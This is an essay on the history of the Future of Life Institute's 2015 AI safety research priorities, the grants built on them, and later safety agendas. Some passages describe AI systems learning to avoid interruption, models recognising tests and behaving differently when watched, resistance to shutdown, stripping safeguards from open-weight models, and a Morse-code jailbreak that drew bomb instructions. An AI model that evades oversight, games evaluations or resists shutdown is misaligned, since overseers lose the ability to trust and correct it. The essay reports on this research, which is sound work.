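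Atkinson objected mostly to how people talked about the risk. He supported funding for safety, but thought that "apocalyptic terms" would turn the public against research that might end poverty and cure diseases, according to InsideSources. His reason, given in ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), was that talk of doomsday could dry up research funds or cause a backlash. Soares replied that even a 5% chance of human extinction would be enormously important. He also admitted that the press made the subject hard to discuss, since articles about him usually included two pictures of the Terminator.

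ITIF repeated the charge in a report that December. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, objected to the report's terms "Luddites" and "AI detractors". They pointed out that investment in AI had grown to record levels while the safety debate intensified, so Atkinson's fear about funding had not come true. They added that a visible failure, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could do more to slow AI by damaging public confidence. Weld and Etzioni had made this argument in 1994.

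The June panel came early enough to prompt the sentence in *AI Magazine*, but the December report probably did not, since the issue was due out the same month. The dispute continued in January 2016, when Musk and Hawking won a "Luddite award" and ITIF (2016) quoted Atkinson as saying that Musk was "the antithesis of a Luddite" but that "their tone scares people". Ng's newsletter later used the phrase itself. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of looking for whatever arguments will slow AI down, though it expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction.

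### What did a signature mean?

In August 2015, GiveWell was unsure whether the letter's signatories had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, but argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If they had meant to, their opinion made the risk more credible. Otherwise, they had signed without engaging with the question, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so.

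GiveWell overlooked a third possibility, that a signatory had thought about the risk and found it small. Selman had said roughly this in January, and Dietterich and Horvitz argued for the same view in October, so their signatures aren't evidence that they were alarmed about the risk or had neglected it.

A letter's wording affects what its signatures reveal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers think loss of control is a serious danger, and that 90% of these worried researchers and 60% of the others would sign a mild letter in support of research on robust and beneficial AI. That gives 18 + 48 = 66 signatures, only 27% of them from worried people. Suppose also that 80% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others would sign a blunt letter stating that loss of control is a serious danger. That gives 16 + 4 = 20 signatures, 80% of them from worried people.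 The mild letter is better for building support but worse for finding out what researchers believe.

FLI chose the mild letter, and it seems to have worked. By December, leading researchers were debating AI safety at a major machine learning conference, and even Ng approved of the research. The wording was only part of the reason, since Conn also lists Bostrom's book, Musk's money and the founding of OpenAI among the events that brought safety to researchers' attention. But a blunter text would probably have lost the support of Selman and Etzioni, and perhaps Dietterich and Horvitz, whose backing gave the letter much of its authority within the field.

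The letter let people sign without agreeing about the risk, which was fair as long as nobody treated their signatures as a sign that they agreed. Russell and Tegmark came close to doing so in their reply to ITIF, where they wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed "the beneficial-AI agenda". This answered the charge of Luddism well, but it would have been a poor answer to someone who doubted that superintelligence was dangerous.

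Some signatories treated the existence of safety research as a reason to worry less. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney and an early signatory, later called Musk's warnings "alarmist". In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, he said that most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years. He also expected "a healthy research community", which the letter had asked for, to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then.

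The forum writer who rejected MIRI's ideas but praised FLI for funding practical research argued that what mattered was "not what you believe, but what you do about it". For short-term research, this is a good defense of the document's wording, because verified software is useful whatever its funders fear. It is a weaker defense for research on corrigibility, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to fund it.

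### How the community formed

The ethicist Wendell Wallach, speaking at the Carnegie Council (2018), recalled that FLI had brought "all of the key leaders in the AI community" to Puerto Rico, and that he was one of the few participants from outside it. The makeup of the group helps explain why computer scientists accepted the result, but it also meant that specialists in ethics and policy had a smaller role at the start. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist on ITIF's panel, thought such an imbalance was dangerous. "You cannot leave this up to the AI researchers," he said, calling his own profession "an arrogant crew".

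Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) described Russell's book *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. Readers of the review disagreed about Russell's style. One was suspicious of simplifying an argument to avoid scaring off influential people, since a writer who distorts what he tells others may also distort his own thinking. Another admired Russell's talent for building the case "from normality", but wondered whether it was a talent or just the way he had come to the subject. Someone who had talked with Russell thought it was mostly the latter. If so, the academic tone of the 2015 document was not simply a disguise for MIRI's ideas. Russell had written about learning an actor's goals from its behaviour in 1998, before MIRI existed.

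The most critical scholarship on the AI safety community concerns how it maintains its beliefs. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce each other, and that the community's moral convictions have become fused with its claims to knowledge. These critics often contrast AI safety with AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms. Defenders reply that both fields study AI's consequences for society and differ mostly in emphasis.

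Ahmed and colleagues' criticism is a good reason to seek judgements from outside the community, but it does not show that the community's arguments are wrong. The 2015 letter provided some outside judgements. Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, who had built their careers in mainstream AI, agreed that loss of control was worth studying, but not that it was likely.

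## How did it shape the 2015 grants, and what did they produce?

Six months after the open letter appeared, Dietterich and Selman both won grants to work on AI safety. They were among 37 recipients in a competition that FLI funded mostly with Musk's gift. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) describes the priorities document as "the basis" of the grant programme.

### The call for proposals

The call for grant proposals drew on the document's wording. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), a web copy of the call, lists verification, validity, security and control as its computer science topics and defines them almost as the document does. FLI kept the questions of whether the system was built right and whether it was the right system to build, but dropped the question of whether a system built wrong could be fixed. It also reused the questions about liability, weapons, privacy and how a self-driving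 car should weigh a small chance of injury against expensive damage.

Some of the copying was hasty. In the checklist for judging AI policies, the last criterion is the ability to adapt to changing circumstances "to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". The quoted words belong to the definition of security, so somebody probably pasted them in by accident.

FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) said the programme aimed at the sort of research the priorities document described. The call referred applicants to the longer survey for more examples. Any project to make AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, even if neither document listed it, but work that only made AI more capable was not.

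FLI wrote more bluntly for grant applicants than Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had for the open letter's signatories. Its call for proposals mentioned the concern that machines could replace people "on the job market and perhaps altogether". The call also gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far surpass its current abilities, whereas the priorities document had recommended near-term and long-term research without ranking them. A near-term problem could qualify if solving it was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution.

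FLI offered two main kinds of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would fund a small group for up to three years. Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would fund a new centre for AI policy and forecasting. FLI expected to spend very roughly 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, depending on what people proposed.

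FLI wanted to fund work that would not otherwise happen because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It told applicants that the projects it was looking for would generally be poor candidates for funding from DARPA, a company laboratory or the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American funder of academic research.

FLI hoped to attract established academics, but most of them had built their careers on the kind of research that conventional funders support, so the easiest proposal for them to write was a variation on what they were already doing. FLI warned in the FAQ that it would not fund researchers who were "fishing for money" by presenting an existing programme as safety research. If it funded one by mistake, it would not renew the grant.

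### From almost 300 proposals to 37 awards

Applicants had from 22 January to 1 March to send a short summary, according to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015). FLI invited the most promising to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. A review panel made the final choices in late June, and on 1 July Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced 37 winners out of almost 300 applicants. The applicants had requested a total of $105 million, and the awards came to about 6% of that.

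Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start because it was considering contributing money. One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and ten advanced, probably because of his support. Four of them eventually won grants.

By May, Open Philanthropy had decided that the $6 million of Musk's gift set aside for this round would not cover all the good proposals, so it added $1,186,000. About eight of the 37 winners were below the funding cut-off at that point, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants.

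The extra money also helped with an awkward condition on Musk's $6 million, which FLI had to spend at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year. If FLI gave $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects and the other $1.5 million to three-year projects, the three-year projects would again need $1.5 million in each later year, leaving $500,000 unused in both the second and third years. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects, partly to fit the three-year schedule.

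The call for proposals had given $100,000 as the bottom of the funding range, but FLI advised finalists that requests for less than that had a better chance. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000. The call also capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who wondered whether a full proposal was worth the effort for so little money. They stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

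Open Philanthropy suspected this was one reason deep learning was under-represented. Only two of the project summaries in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* mention deep learning by name, and together those projects received $141,642, or 2% of the money. In hindsight this was a serious gap, since nearly all of today's leading AI systems depend on deep learning.

### How much did FLI award?

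FLI has published different totals for the grants. The announcement gives about $7 million. The annual report for 2015 gives $7.1 million, but the 37 awards it lists add up to $6,704,830. A later page, FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

The higher figures are close to the $7,186,000 available, which was $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The sum of the list is the amount the panel recommended. The $6.5 million may be what FLI finally paid, because it reviewed each project every year and could reduce or end grants. The "$11M" in the announcement's title is Musk's full $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's contribution. FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's money later, on whichever areas looked most promising.

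### Where the money went

The following table uses the project summaries to sort the awards under the document's headings and two more from the call. FLI itself did not sort them by the document's headings.

| Heading | Lead researchers | Awards | Dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Aiken, Ermon, Ramana Kumar, Platzer, Steunebrink | 5 | 784,213 | 12% |
| Validity | Conitzer, Dietterich, Evans, Fallenstein, Herd, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Parkes, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Weld, Ziebart | 14 | 2,624,138 | 39% |
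| Security | Rubinstein, Weller | 2 | 148,532 | 2% |
| Control | Christiano, Veloso | 2 | 250,000 | 4% |
| Law and ethics | Asaro, Roff, Wooldridge | 3 | 378,892 | 6% |
| Economics | Webb, Wellman | 2 | 276,318 | 4% |
| Policy and forecasting | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman | 5 | 1,793,930 | 27% |
| Education and conferences | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach | 4 | 448,807 | 7% |

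Some of these choices are debatable. Fallenstein's project at MIRI included corrigibility, which would put it under control, but most of its other topics come under validity in the document. Conitzer, Rossi and Weld wanted to build ethical rules into machines. The document discusses that subject under both validity and law and ethics, while the call lists it only under law and ethics. Moving those three projects changes the comparison with FLI's expectations:

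| Area | Expected | Awarded | Awarded, with machine ethics under ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 57% | 47% |
| Policy | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Education | 15% | 7% | 7% |

On either count, education received less than half of its expected share. Policy exceeded its share only because of the $1.5 million centre, which received 22% of all the money. The other four policy projects received less than $300,000 in total.

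Within computer science, validity received more than twice as much money as the other three headings combined. Many of the winners worked on how a machine can learn what people want or how it should behave in situations unlike its training data. Security received little, even though it had its own section in both halves of the document. A researcher whose group had proposed work on containing AI systems later complained that nobody had received money for that.

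At least 13 of the 37 summaries or abstracts mention machines that match or surpass human intelligence. Those projects received about 45% of the money, and half of that share went to the centre. So FLI favoured long-term work, as it had promised in the call, without making the competition mainly about superintelligence. MIRI's mathematics received $250,000 through Fallenstein's grant, a little under 4% of the total, though one forum commenter had feared it would absorb much of the money.

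People who had worked on the priorities document also did well. Russell, its first author, received $342,727, the largest project grant. Dietterich, Selman and Heather Roff, who had all commented on the draft, received $361,868 between them. Together, the four received over a tenth of the total. Expert reviewers judged the proposals, and these were obvious people to fund in such a small field, but they had also helped decide what the field should study.

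### What the projects proposed

Two projects took opposite approaches to verifying machines that modify themselves. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge asked for $36,750 to program simple agents that reason about their own successors, using partial remedies for the Löbian obstacle that had existed only as proofs on paper. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, thought such proofs relied on unrealistic assumptions and proved little. He received $196,650 to study machines that make many small, reversible changes to themselves, test each one against experience, and drop those that fail. His approach avoids the logical obstacle because it does not require certainty, but a test can only detect a harmful change after the machine has tried it.

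Several of the validity projects dealt with unfamiliar situations. Dietterich ($200,000) wanted AI systems to notice events their designers had not anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Percy Liang of Stanford ($255,160) planned, among other things, to train systems for the worst case within a range of possible conditions rather than the average case.

Suppose a car maker has two programs for recognising pedestrians. The first misses 1% of them in sunshine and 20% in fog, and the second misses 4% in sunshine and 5% in fog. If 95% of the training data comes from sunny days and the rest from foggy ones, the first program misses 1.95% on average and the second 4.05%, so ordinary training favours the first. Training for the worst case favours the second, because its highest miss rate is 5%, compared with 20% for the first. However, the second program misses more pedestrians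 on sunny days, and worst-case training protects only against conditions that somebody thought to include.

FLI also funded work on a kind of attack the document had overlooked. Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne ($98,532) proposed software for testing how easily an attacker could fool a learned model or corrupt its training data. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech ($121,642) wanted to predict when a deep network would be wrong, and mentioned such networks' weakness to adversarial examples.

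The document used the phrase "meaningful human control" of weapons without defining it. Roff ($136,918) planned to work out what the phrase should mean and to publish a free dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons.

In economics, Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to find the best tax policy for the transition to a fully automated economy. He worried that automation might undermine the taxes needed to cope with it. Suppose supporting each unemployed person in an economy of 100 people costs 10 units. With 20 people unemployed, the other 80 pay 2.5 units each. With 60 unemployed, the other 40 pay 15 each, which gives them less reason to do the work that produces further progress. Webb hoped that some paths of taxes and subsidies would avoid this problem.

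The $1.5 million went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. Its researchers would develop and test policies for governments and companies before anyone built an AI system that surpassed people in most areas. Bostrom argued in his summary that policy on earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come only after people were using them.

FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits Bostrom's grant with a paper on whether AI developers should share their work openly and a technical paper on control, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to keep a learning system from factoring interruptions into its decisions.

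Suppose a robot can do task A, worth 10 points, or task B, worth 8. People interrupt half of its attempts at A, and an interrupted attempt earns nothing. If the robot averages all its attempts, it values A at 5 and switches to B, so it has learned to avoid the task that people interrupt. If it leaves the interrupted attempts out of its calculation, it values A at 10 and keeps choosing it, and people can still interrupt it whenever they need to. This removes one reason to avoid interruptions, which comes from learning by trial and error. A system that could foresee an interruption and plan around it would need a different remedy.

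Some grants were much smaller. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which studies when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow, received $49,310. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) that this and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

The education grants mostly supported young people. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) planned a workshop in reasoning skills for 45 promising AI students, and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford planned a summer programme for gifted high-school students. Another education grant gave Wendell Wallach $180,000 for three workshops on designing safe autonomous machines, intended to bring together specialists who were often unaware of each other's work.

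### Papers, workshops and a review

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by the end of 2016. The 87 include every workshop that a grant recipient helped to organise or attended, but the grants paid for only 15. FLI's list of publications includes a working paper and a technical report, so either some listed items don't count towards the 43 or not all of the 43 were peer-reviewed.

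The grants also may not have produced all of these papers. Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to develop ways of inferring people's preferences when they procrastinate or make other consistent mistakes. FLI lists two of his 2015 papers on this subject. The grant period began that September, so he and his colleagues had probably started the work before the money arrived.

Open Philanthropy published a fuller assessment after the projects had run for a year and a half. Dewey, by then its programme officer for AI risk, judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and were unlikely to have happened without the competition. These judgements were tentative because nobody at Open Philanthropy had studied the projects in depth.

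The assessment was less favourable about the rest. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Those recipients would quite likely have done similar work anyway. Six grants went to policy and strategy projects. At least some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway, and Open Philanthropy thought it probably would not have funded them itself. It was more positive about the grants to CFAR and its summer programme, and later supported both directly.

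Of the eight projects that had been below the cut-off, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy was also surprised that many of the three-year projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

Open Philanthropy's main worry, which had grown, was that researchers might "nominally address" AI safety while continuing with work they would have done anyway. FLI had tried to guard against this. Open Philanthropy gave no examples, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, but FLI's own list shows that the boundary could be unclear. One paper credited to Russell's grant presents a more efficient way for a program to search through possible future moves, by grouping similar situations together. FLI described the benefit as allowing artificial agents "further foresight". That makes AI more capable, which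 the call had said was not enough to qualify. The paper is one of several from the grant, and better planning may also be useful in safety research, but FLI's description doesn't mention such a use.

Open Philanthropy had ties to the grant competition it assessed. Dewey had co-written the priorities document and helped FLI run the competition. Amodei had sat on the panel, and Steinhardt, one of the winners, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication. Everyone involved had reasons to want the grants to look successful, so the assessment's doubts are more persuasive than its praise. The assessment mostly avoided naming projects, so outsiders can't check the doubts or the praise.

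If its judgements were right, about a third of the projects were good investments that would not otherwise have existed. That is a respectable result for the first competition in a field with few specialists. Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to run a second call for technical research.

### Did the NSF and DARPA follow?

On 28 August 2015, the NSF announced in a *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) that it intended to support research on "self-monitoring and self-assessing intelligent systems". Open Philanthropy understood that the NSF's programme director Hector Munoz-Avila had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and that Russell had argued for including some language similar to FLI's call. Much of that call came from the priorities document, so some of the document's ideas may have reached the NSF this way.

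There is better evidence that the open letter influenced the NSF than that the grants did. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant competition had played any part in Munoz-Avila's approach. The NSF's announcement came four days before the grant period began, so the funded research cannot have prompted it. The NSF also used its existing Robust Intelligence programme, so the announcement alone doesn't show that it spent more on such research than it would have otherwise.

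The case for an effect on DARPA is much weaker. Open Philanthropy thought that DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which funds systems that can give people reasons for their decisions, might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but it had no specific information that one caused the other. The programme's subject overlaps with a project by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who received $200,000 to make robots explain their actions. But Veloso noted in her abstract that AI researchers had worked on explanation for a long time, so DARPA could have taken up the subject without FLI.

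Open Philanthropy did come to think that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence over what the NSF and DARPA fund than it had expected. If so, a respected researcher's recommendation could direct more money to the subject than FLI had to give.

### Value alignment at Berkeley

Russell's project is the clearest case of a grant leading to the proposed result. In his abstract, reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, he proposed a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". He and his colleagues published that extension in 2016, as the game in which a robot learns what a human wants, and followed it with their analysis of the off switch the same year.

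Russell explained the idea to Kumar with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He said that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, but not the final truth. A robot that had learned enough about Midas would have asked whether he wanted his food and relatives to turn to gold too.

The project also brought new people into the subject. In spring 2016, Russell taught a graduate course, "Human-Compatible AI", to about 20 doctoral students from several disciplines and five undergraduates, and the group kept meeting weekly afterward. That summer, Open Philanthropy gave more than $5.5 million, about sixteen times FLI's grant, to set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell at Berkeley. The center's possible research topics included value alignment, and its collaborators included Selman and Michael Wellman, who had each won their own FLI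 grants.

FLI's grant was only partly responsible for what Russell produced. He had worked on the subject for years and was prominent enough to raise funds elsewhere. But the grant came early, paid for the first version of the theory, and brought his plans to the attention of a much larger funder, Open Philanthropy, which listed his project among the promising ones when it explained its contribution to the competition.

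Companies adopted training from human feedback instead of Russell's game. Paul Christiano, who helped develop that training, had also won an FLI grant, of $50,000. He proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have wanted if the operator had been involved in the decision. He saw that the system might wrongly predict what the operator would want, and that the operator might not understand the decision well enough to judge it. The second difficulty still affects training from human feedback, because people can reward good answers only if they can recognise them.

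### Mathematics at MIRI

Fallenstein's project was the closest to the priorities document, which its abstract cites at the start. MIRI's researchers planned to improve their simplified models of corrigible agents, look for a theory of agents that are part of their environment, and study cooperation between agents. They also hoped to start work on what they called ontology identification, the problem of locating the things a goal refers to within a machine's own model of the world.

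FLI credits the grant with Critch's version of Löb's theorem and the paper on logical induction. Critch's theorem fits the part of the proposal about cooperation. Logical induction, the more influential result, is not among the specific aims in the abstract. FLI's money helped researchers follow their best idea, which a funder that insisted on the original plan might have missed. Logical induction also helped MIRI win its 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy, which was fifteen times as large as Fallenstein's.

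## What did later research agendas keep from it?

FLI's grants funded a few years of work. By the end of 2016, the priorities document was one of several research agendas, and later writers kept more of its vocabulary than of its mathematics.

### The agendas compared

The first major successor was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other machine learning researchers published in June 2016. It replaced the 2015 document's four computer science headings with five practical problems, illustrated with the example of a cleaning robot. Two of its authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the 2015 letter and won FLI grants.

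In October 2016 the US government released its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. One of its seven strategies covers safety and security, and another covers ethics and law. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team proposed a shorter scheme in a blog post. It consists of specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (withstanding surprises and attacks) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system while it runs).

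*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorted 29 research directions by whether they concern understanding an AI system, instructing it, or keeping or regaining control when understanding and instruction fail. It also separated cases with one person or one system from cases with many. A year later, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which used its own four headings.

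The later agenda most similar to the 2015 document is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It sets out what more than 100 people from 11 countries agreed needed studying when they met in Singapore in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated it after a second meeting.

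| Agenda | Its own headings | What became of the four 2015 headings |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, unfamiliar conditions | None remains; most of the content is validity |
| US strategic plan, 2016 | Under safety: explainability, trust, verification and validation, attacks, long-term safety | Verification and validation remain by name, security in substance |
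| DeepMind, 2018 | Specification, robustness, assurance | Roughly validity, security and control under new names |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Comprehension, instruction, control | Control remains; verification is one of the 29 directions |
| *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | None remains |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Risk assessment, development, control | Control remains; validation and verification are parts of development |
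| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | The same three, plus societal resilience | As in 2025 |

### Citation and influence

At least three of these agendas cite the document. Amodei and his co-authors listed it among earlier calls for safety research, and noted that it covered more topics than their own paper but discussed accidents more briefly. Critch and Krueger compared it and four other agendas with their own. They also wrote that no technical agenda they knew of discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. This fairly describes the 2015 document, whose authors had avoided the term.

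The third citation is minor. Song and colleagues cite the document once, in a list of works on how rigid optimisation can lead an AI system to sabotage. They don't cite it for their definitions, and it isn't among the 13 research frameworks they say they synthesised, all of which date from 2021 or later. The 2026 update cites Russell's book *Human Compatible* at the same point instead. Horvitz and colleagues also left the document out of their 2024 list of priorities, although Horvitz had commented on its draft.

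The document influenced the Singapore reports more than citations suggest. Both glossaries define validation with the question "did I build the right system?" and verification with "did I build the system right?" The wording alone is weak evidence of influence, because software engineers had used this pair of questions for decades, and Song and colleagues describe the terms as central to systems engineering. The phrase "verification and validation" in the American plan is weak evidence for the same reason.

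Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning about unsafe autonomous agents is a better clue. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* uses the quotation to introduce its four headings, and both Singapore reports use the same words to introduce the steps of specifying, validating, designing and verifying a system. The quotation is unlikely to have come from a standard engineering manual. It could have come from another source, since Amodei and his co-authors had cited the same paper, but its placement suggests that somebody was working from the 2015 text or remembered it.

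The overlap between the two groups makes this more likely. Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who had all supported the 2015 letter, sat on the eight-member planning committee in 2025, and Tegmark also helped coordinate the writing. Steinhardt and Richard Mallah, who had given "major input" to the original document, were among the contributors, but Dewey was not. In 2026 Russell, Tegmark and Bengio sat on a steering committee of 14, and Jaan Tallinn contributed.

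The terms "verification" and "validity" had changed meaning by then. Verification no longer required a proof. Song and colleagues accept "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees", so a month of failed attempts to make a chatbot misbehave can count as evidence. They use "validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and call the 2015 idea of validity "validation". They omit the question of how to fix a system that was built wrong, though monitoring and intervention cover similar ground.

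### Testing what nobody designed

The largest addition in later agendas is the evaluation of trained models. The 2015 document mentions "reliable and secure test-beds" in half a sentence. It mostly assumes that engineers choose a design and then check it, but the developers of a language model often discover what it can do only after training it. Song and colleagues give the example of a released model that explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code.

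If testers hold 1,000 conversations with a model and nothing goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a model that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At a million conversations a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Bengio and colleagues report that some models now recognise tests and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much of this in one Claude model that it declined to treat its test results as reliable evidence of alignment.

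The 2015 document does not include interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. Interpretability might expose a model that behaves well only when watched. The Singapore reports became more cautious about it within a year. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that such techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". Bengio and colleagues note that some developers now use them alongside other tests, but say it is unclear whether they offer much practical value beyond that of simpler methods.

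Another new subject is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check. Two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a weaker trusted model might supervise a stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The second method works only if every link in the chain works. If each of three links works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 73% of the time (0.9³). Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody has verified the alignment of the supervising models. They add that better oversight also helps companies build systems that people cannot monitor, so the research does not necessarily improve safety.

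The 2015 definition of control assumes that someone still has possession of the system. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. One remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In one experiment they cite, a model trained without text related to biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to later attempts to teach it the subject than a model with safeguards added after training. Their new section on societal resilience covers what to do when prevention fails, such as patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

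Both Singapore reports also include a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, a later work by FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre. The diagram describes human-level general AI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither autonomous nor general, so it is easy to control. Song and colleagues suggest research on systems deliberately built without one of the three properties. The nearest idea in the 2015 document is Bostrom's "domestic" goals, which limit a system's goals rather than its capabilities.

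### What dropped out

Proofs about self-modifying agents were the first topic that mainstream agendas dropped. *Concrete Problems* does not call for them, because Amodei and his co-authors wanted problems that researchers could test on the machine learning systems of the time. The American plan of 2016, published four months later, still called for value frameworks that would provably withstand self-modification.

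Decision theory lasted longer in a few agendas. Critch and Krueger devoted one of their 29 research directions to how agents behave when they can read each other's source code, a subject the 2015 document had covered under correlated agents. Song and colleagues kept one paragraph on "corrigibility and agent foundations", which cites MIRI's corrigibility paper and mentions game theory and self-modification. Bengio and colleagues dropped decision theory. Their section on interactions between AI agents covers cooperation and collusion but includes no theory of how an ideal agent should reason, and they leave out logical uncertainty.

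Later agendas kept shutdown as a topic, but in a more practical form. The 2026 report treats resistance to shutdown as a behaviour for testers to measure, and its companion report on AI agents lists "interruptibility" among ten principles of risk management. Neither report requires anyone to design an agent that has no reason to resist shutdown.

Later agendas have also returned to self-improvement, but without the proofs. AI companies now use their models to develop and evaluate new ones, so the old question of how one version can establish that the next is trustworthy has become practical. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to measure how much of this work AI does, whether automated safety research keeps up with automated capability research, and how plausible an "intelligence explosion" is. These are reasonable things to measure, but the results would not provide the guarantee sought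 in 2015.

Both Singapore reports exclude policy research, so the 2015 document's sections on law and economics have no direct successor there, although the reports do call for studies of how AI affects jobs and inequality. Bengio and colleagues also exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars, the favourite example in 2015.

The abandoned topics may still be worth studying. A text that a hundred people from companies, universities and governments must agree on will favour subjects many of them already work on, and very few people work on the theory of self-trust. But anyone who thinks this theory is essential has to explain why the agendas that dropped it have been more useful to the people testing today's models.

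### From research to prohibition

FLI's own position changed more than the agendas did. In 2015 it asked for more research but did not ask for limits on development. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. FLI argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It wanted the pause used to develop shared safety rules that outside experts could audit.

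Russell, Bengio, Musk, Wozniak and Tallinn, who had signed the first letter, also signed the one calling for a pause. Several other prominent supporters of the first letter did not. Yann LeCun opposed the pause in a public discussion with Andrew Ng, and both argued that governments should regulate products rather than research. Nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, published their own letter, in which they acknowledged the risks but did not ask for a pause.

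Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, known for their work on the harms of language models, objected that FLI was worrying about imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers and took people's data. Yudkowsky, by contrast, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter's date.

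In October 2025 FLI released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. FLI said that leading companies now openly aimed to build superintelligence within a decade, and listed dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. The 2015 document had treated such machines as a possibility worth insuring against.

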